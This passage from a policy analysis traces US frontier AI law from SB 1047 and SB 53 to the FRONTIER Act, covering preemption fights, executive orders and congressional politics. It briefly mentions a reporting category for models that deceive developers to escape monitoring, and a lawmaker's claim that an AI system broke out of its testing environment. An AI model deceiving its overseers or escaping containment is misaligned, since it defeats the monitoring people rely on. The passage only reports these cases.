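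Wiener had the better argument about a company that left San Francisco but kept selling to Californians, since California normally has power over products sold in its own market. But the law's text lacked the link to that market that he described, which supported the firm's argument. A judge trying to save the law might have read that link into it, so that it covered only developers that trained models in California or offered them there.

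a16z's two arguments, that the bill would burden interstate commerce and that developers would leave California, also weakened each other. Developers could escape the bill by leaving only if it stopped at the state line, which would make the burden on interstate commerce smaller. The burden would be greater if the bill still applied to developers who moved to Seattle, but then leaving would not help them. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, though, and a16z did not have to choose between the two arguments in a letter.

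A year later, *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) developed the firm's position. It argued that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders, and that congressional inaction did not give states authority to fill the gap "with sweeping AI laws". Inaction does not grant that authority, which comes from a state's police power, but it does not remove it either. The paper's division between markets and uses is also hard to reconcile with Proposition 12, which regulated how farmers produced pork, not how Californians used it.

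Some constitutional objections would have applied equally to a federal law with the same wording. The firm complained that terms such as "reasonable assurance" were too vague. A developer might also have argued that a compulsory safety protocol violated its freedom of speech, as NetChoice had argued about risk reports under the children's design code.

### The Trump administration's challenges

No court ruled on SB 1047 because Newsom vetoed it. But by the end of 2025, California had enacted SB 53 and the federal government had come to oppose state AI laws. On 11 December, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in which he complained that state laws "sometimes impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

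An executive order cannot strike down a state law, so Trump told other officials to act. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Attorney General was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge unlawful state laws. The Secretary of Commerce was to identify state laws that conflicted with federal AI policy and withhold from those states the broadband money that remained after they had paid for building networks. Losing that money might persuade a legislature to repeal a law, but it would not make the law invalid.

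The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force could sue on the ground that a state was unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce, but it would have to contend with the Supreme Court's pork decision, National Pork Producers Council v. Ross. Government lawyers could no longer win simply by showing that a state law changed how companies behaved elsewhere. They would also have to persuade judges who, like Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, have doubts about the doctrine behind such suits. SB 53 is harder to challenge than SB 1047 would have been, because publishing a safety policy and reporting incidents burdens a developer much less than withholding a model. The task force would have its best chance against a law that imposed duties before training and had no link to the state's market.

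Trump also asked two agencies to look for ways to preempt state AI laws under existing federal law. In his order, he told the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could override transparency laws such as SB 53, but the FCC would need authority from Congress to adopt it, which it lacked in *Mozilla*. Authority over AI models would be harder to find in the Communications Act than authority over broadband.

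The order told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices displaces state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. The FTC's proposed statement relied on implied preemption, on the theory that a company would break federal law by obeying a state law that forces its model to mislead customers.

Such a policy statement does not bind courts, and since *Loper Bright*, judges have interpreted federal statutes without deferring to agencies. Even if courts accepted the theory, it would have little effect on frontier safety laws. Protecting a model from theft or reporting an accident deceives nobody. A rule that stopped a model from giving accurate instructions for making a pathogen would come closer to requiring deception because it would suppress a truthful answer, but refusing to answer is not making a false statement.

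The theory was aimed more at laws like Colorado's AI Act. Trump had singled out the act in the order, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". Opponents challenged it in court in 2026, but Colorado's legislature rewrote it before any ruling, so the cases did not settle what a state may require of AI developers. A ruling would have been an imperfect guide to frontier laws anyway, because Colorado's act dealt with decisions about jobs, loans and homes, where a state can usually identify a resident affected by the system.

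## Whether Congress would have acted if California had waited

In 2024 Zoe Lofgren wrote that Congress and the Biden administration were "both moving" on AI, and OpenAI named three federal bills it supported. Wiener doubted that Congress would act, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared that it would not act in time. By early December 2026, more than two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Congress had passed no statute imposing safety duties on frontier developers.

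Wiener and Amodei have been right so far, but in 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried twice to stop states from regulating AI, and in 2026 members of both parties introduced a frontier safety bill that closely resembled SB 53.

### The moratorium of 2025

In 2025, Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget package that the Senate could pass by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of federal and state proposals, the moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. It would not have replaced those laws with any safety duties for developers.

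Backers of a proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws shortened it to five years in search of a compromise. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.

The moratorium covered almost every kind of state AI law, not just those on frontier models, so the lopsided vote against it is weak evidence of support for state action on frontier models. *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), from the progressive news site Common Dreams, quotes the consumer group Public Citizen, which credited the defeat to an alliance that included social conservatives, parents' groups, doctors and campaigners for children's safety online. Many of them had little interest in biological weapons or AI models escaping human control.

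No state had a frontier safety law in force at that point, because neither Hochul nor Newsom had yet signed one. The moratorium's backers were reacting to state AI bills in general. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 such bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131.

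### More attempts to stop the states

In November 2025 President Trump complained of "overregulation by the States" and asked Republicans to put a ban in the annual defense bill or pass it separately. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were already circulating new language. This attempt also failed, and in December Trump turned to Executive Order 14365, which relied on lawsuits and funding conditions. By March 2026 House leaders and the White House were planning a third attempt, in a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

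On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but had no legal force itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

The administration had also begun to oppose individual state bills. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, had written HB 286, which would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state. On 12 February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286 had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.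 HB 286 resembled SB 53, so the administration was opposing a frontier safety bill specifically, and one from a Republican state.

### The draft of June 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the model's cyber capabilities unprecedented. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, saw "a remarkable shift" in the policy debate afterwards, above all among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. About 20 months before the announcement, Amodei had estimated that serious misuse might be one to three years away. At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

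On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report safety incidents, and hire federally licensed organisations to check whether their precautions were adequate. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people used them.

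The draft was a considerable change for Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium. It preempted far fewer laws, for less time, and replaced some of them with federal duties.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) used a generous term, saying the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. California would have lost the power to enforce SB 53, although its attorney general could have enforced the federal version.

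According to Trahan's staff, California would also have lost AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark generated images, audio and video. The draft limited reporting duties to frontier companies and replaced the watermarking rule with voluntary standards.

Critics objected mainly to the draft's preemption clause. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, said the draft turned the minimum standards that states had set into a federal maximum. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause in court against a wide range of state laws. Bullock considered the draft the best federal frontier safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought the clause made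 it worse than nothing as written.

### The FRONTIER Act compared with SB 53

The draft covered so many subjects that as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier safety as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more members from each party. One of them, Scott Peters, had joined seven other California Democrats in asking Newsom to veto SB 1047.

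The table compares SB 53 with the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced.

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Companies with heavier duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
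| Scale of catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required, and must meet federal minimum standards |
| Reporting a safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside checks | No audit required | Annual audit; licensed verifiers for the very largest developers |
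| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
| Government power to suspend a model | None | The Secretary of Commerce may suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

Obernolte and Trahan had brought the bill closer to the state laws since June. The June draft had copied California's 15-day reporting period, but the FRONTIER Act used the 72 hours that New York and Illinois required. It also added a register of large developers and their owners, which both those states had, and the state laws' category for incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. But it dropped the whistleblower protection that SB 53 and the June draft both contained.

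The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model went well beyond SB 53. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days and then a final one for 90 days, renewable on new evidence. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day. The act answered one of OpenAI's objections to SB 1047 by giving the decision to suspend to federal officials.

The preemption clause, Section 9, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still have passed general laws, protected children, and regulated the businesses and people who use AI. State attorneys general could have chosen to receive the federal reports and could have sued developers for violations.

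The meaning of "new" in that clause is unclear. A court might read it as exempting duties that SB 53 already imposed, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. As introduced, the bill had no three-year limit, so the preemption would have been permanent unless Congress changed it. According to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Fiefia nevertheless criticised a three-year provision when he discussed the bill in Washington that December.

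The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Obernolte told a conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package. He called the process "frustratingly slow." In July, the bills referred to the House Science Committee had cleared it, but none had reached the floor.

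On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a new summary that proposed replacing the earlier preemption clause with floor preemption. SB 53 could then survive wherever it was stricter, as it is on whistleblowers. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month, so it was unclear who would decide which of two different laws was more protective.

### Did state laws push Congress to act, or to block them?

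On a reading favorable to California, SB 53 and the laws that followed it pushed Congress towards a frontier bill and gave it a text to start from. Trahan's staff supported the second claim when they wrote that the June draft would "elevate leading state-level" laws to national standards. The Future of Privacy Forum compared the provisions and found that they "closely track" the state laws. The draft and the state laws share definitions, reporting periods and even the numerical thresholds for a catastrophe, so the similarity is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

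Parts of the June draft had federal origins. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft took its provisions on the government's AI testing center from the Future of AI Innovation Act, whose first version a Senate committee had approved in 2024. The threshold of 10^26 operations was in Biden's order before it was in the state laws, though state legislators kept it in use after Trump revoked the order.

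It is harder to show that state laws made Congress act at all, because the Mythos announcement could also explain the draft. The draft appeared about two months after that announcement and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, soon after Illinois legislators passed SB 315, so the timing fits both explanations. Obernolte had started preparing part of the package earlier. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that he announced plans in January to put the testing center into law. But giving a testing center a legal basis is very different from regulating developers, so the January announcement does not show when he decided to regulate them.

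The less favorable reading is that state laws diverted federal effort into blocking state regulation. The record from May 2025 to March 2026 fits this reading well, because Republican leaders repeatedly proposed preempting state laws without also proposing a frontier safety law. But they began before SB 53 became law and also objected to state rules on discrimination and chatbots, so California's frontier law was at most part of what provoked them.

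Legislators often state their reasons in a findings section at the start of a bill, but the FRONTIER Act has none, and its sponsors gave different reasons for it. In June, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said the United States should not fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". In a July press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Houchin gave another reason, that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Obernolte and Trahan talked mostly about the speed of the technology and threats to national security. If state laws were the main cause, the sponsors had a reason not to dwell on it, because California's having acted first is not a strong argument to Republicans in Indiana.

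Trahan's revision is a better test of the Republican sponsors' motives than these statements. Its floor preemption keeps the safety duties but gives up most of the power to block state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. If he and the other Republican sponsors abandon the bill over the changes, it will suggest that they supported it on the condition that it limited the states. If they stay, they probably valued the safety duties for their own sake. Early drafts and letters between the two offices would also help, especially if they showed whether the duties or the preemption came first.

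State laws may well have both helped and hindered federal legislation. A developer that already has to publish a safety framework in California gives up little by accepting the same duty in federal law, and gains protection from 49 other states' versions. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told the September conference that large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure and outside audits. Without state laws, companies would have had less to gain from such a bargain. But Congress also had to settle a dispute over preemption before it could pass the duties, and Saxena reported that the preemption clause drew more opposition than anything else in the draft.

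### The year in which California did wait

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 gave the bill's opponents something close to what they had asked for, because no state had a frontier safety law until SB 53 a year later. Congress did not pass one during that year either. Romney's bill lapsed in January 2025 without a vote, and the AI measure that came closest to changing the law on frontier models was the moratorium, which the House passed as part of the budget package.

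This was an imperfect test. Wiener and legislators in New York were openly working on new bills, so members of Congress had reason to expect state laws soon. A year is also a short time for a new Congress, and the president wanted fewer rules for AI. Congress might have acted differently under another president, or if Mythos had appeared a year earlier.

Congress's actions after September 2025 cannot show what it would have done if California had kept waiting. Trahan would have had no California statute to copy, and technology companies would have had one less reason to want a national law. But a frontier bill might also have moved faster without a fight over preemption. Romney's bill is evidence against that, since it stalled when there was no state frontier law to fight over. Mythos would presumably have alarmed officials whatever California did, and it might have led to a federal bill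 by itself.

Members of both parties proposed one bill to impose binding duties on frontier developers before any state had enacted such duties, and another afterwards. Neither bill had received a floor vote by the end of November 2026. Opponents who said in 2024 that Congress took the subject seriously were right about some of its members, but wrong if they meant that a law was near. If California had waited for a federal law, it would have had no frontier AI law by the end of 2026.

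### The Congress that meets in January 2027

Democrats won both houses in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. The law firm expects Democrats to press for frontier safety legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain because Trump will still be president.

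The arithmetic supports that caution. With 56 senators, Democrats still need at least four Republicans to end debate on an ordinary bill. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, far more votes than Democrats have. He has spent much of his term trying to limit state AI laws, so he might not like a bill that leaves the stronger ones in place. Democrats could offer stronger preemption in exchange for his signature, but that would revive the objections to the June draft.

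Some of the obstacles of 2024 have returned too. According to Lau and colleagues, incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own jurisdictions. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer, who ran the AI Insight Forums, as their leader. His opponent, Chris Van Hollen, had supported a joint committee on AI, but Schumer had not said whether he supported one. In the House, more than two dozen members from both parties had joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills.

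States are unlikely to pause while Congress tries again. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's Senate, plans to bring back his frontier bill. He told the December conference that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. But he also thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. OpenAI made a similar argument against SB 1047.

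Wiener won election to the House, so he will be able to vote on the federal law he said California could not wait for. His statements suggest he would support strong national duties but are less clear about preemption. He has long called federal standards the ideal, and in 2024 he was willing to let them preempt SB 1047. In February 2026, though, Route Fifty reported his criticism of a "ham handed" approach to preempting state AI laws. Trahan's floor would let him vote for national duties and keep the stricter parts of SB 53, while Section 9 as introduced would make him choose.
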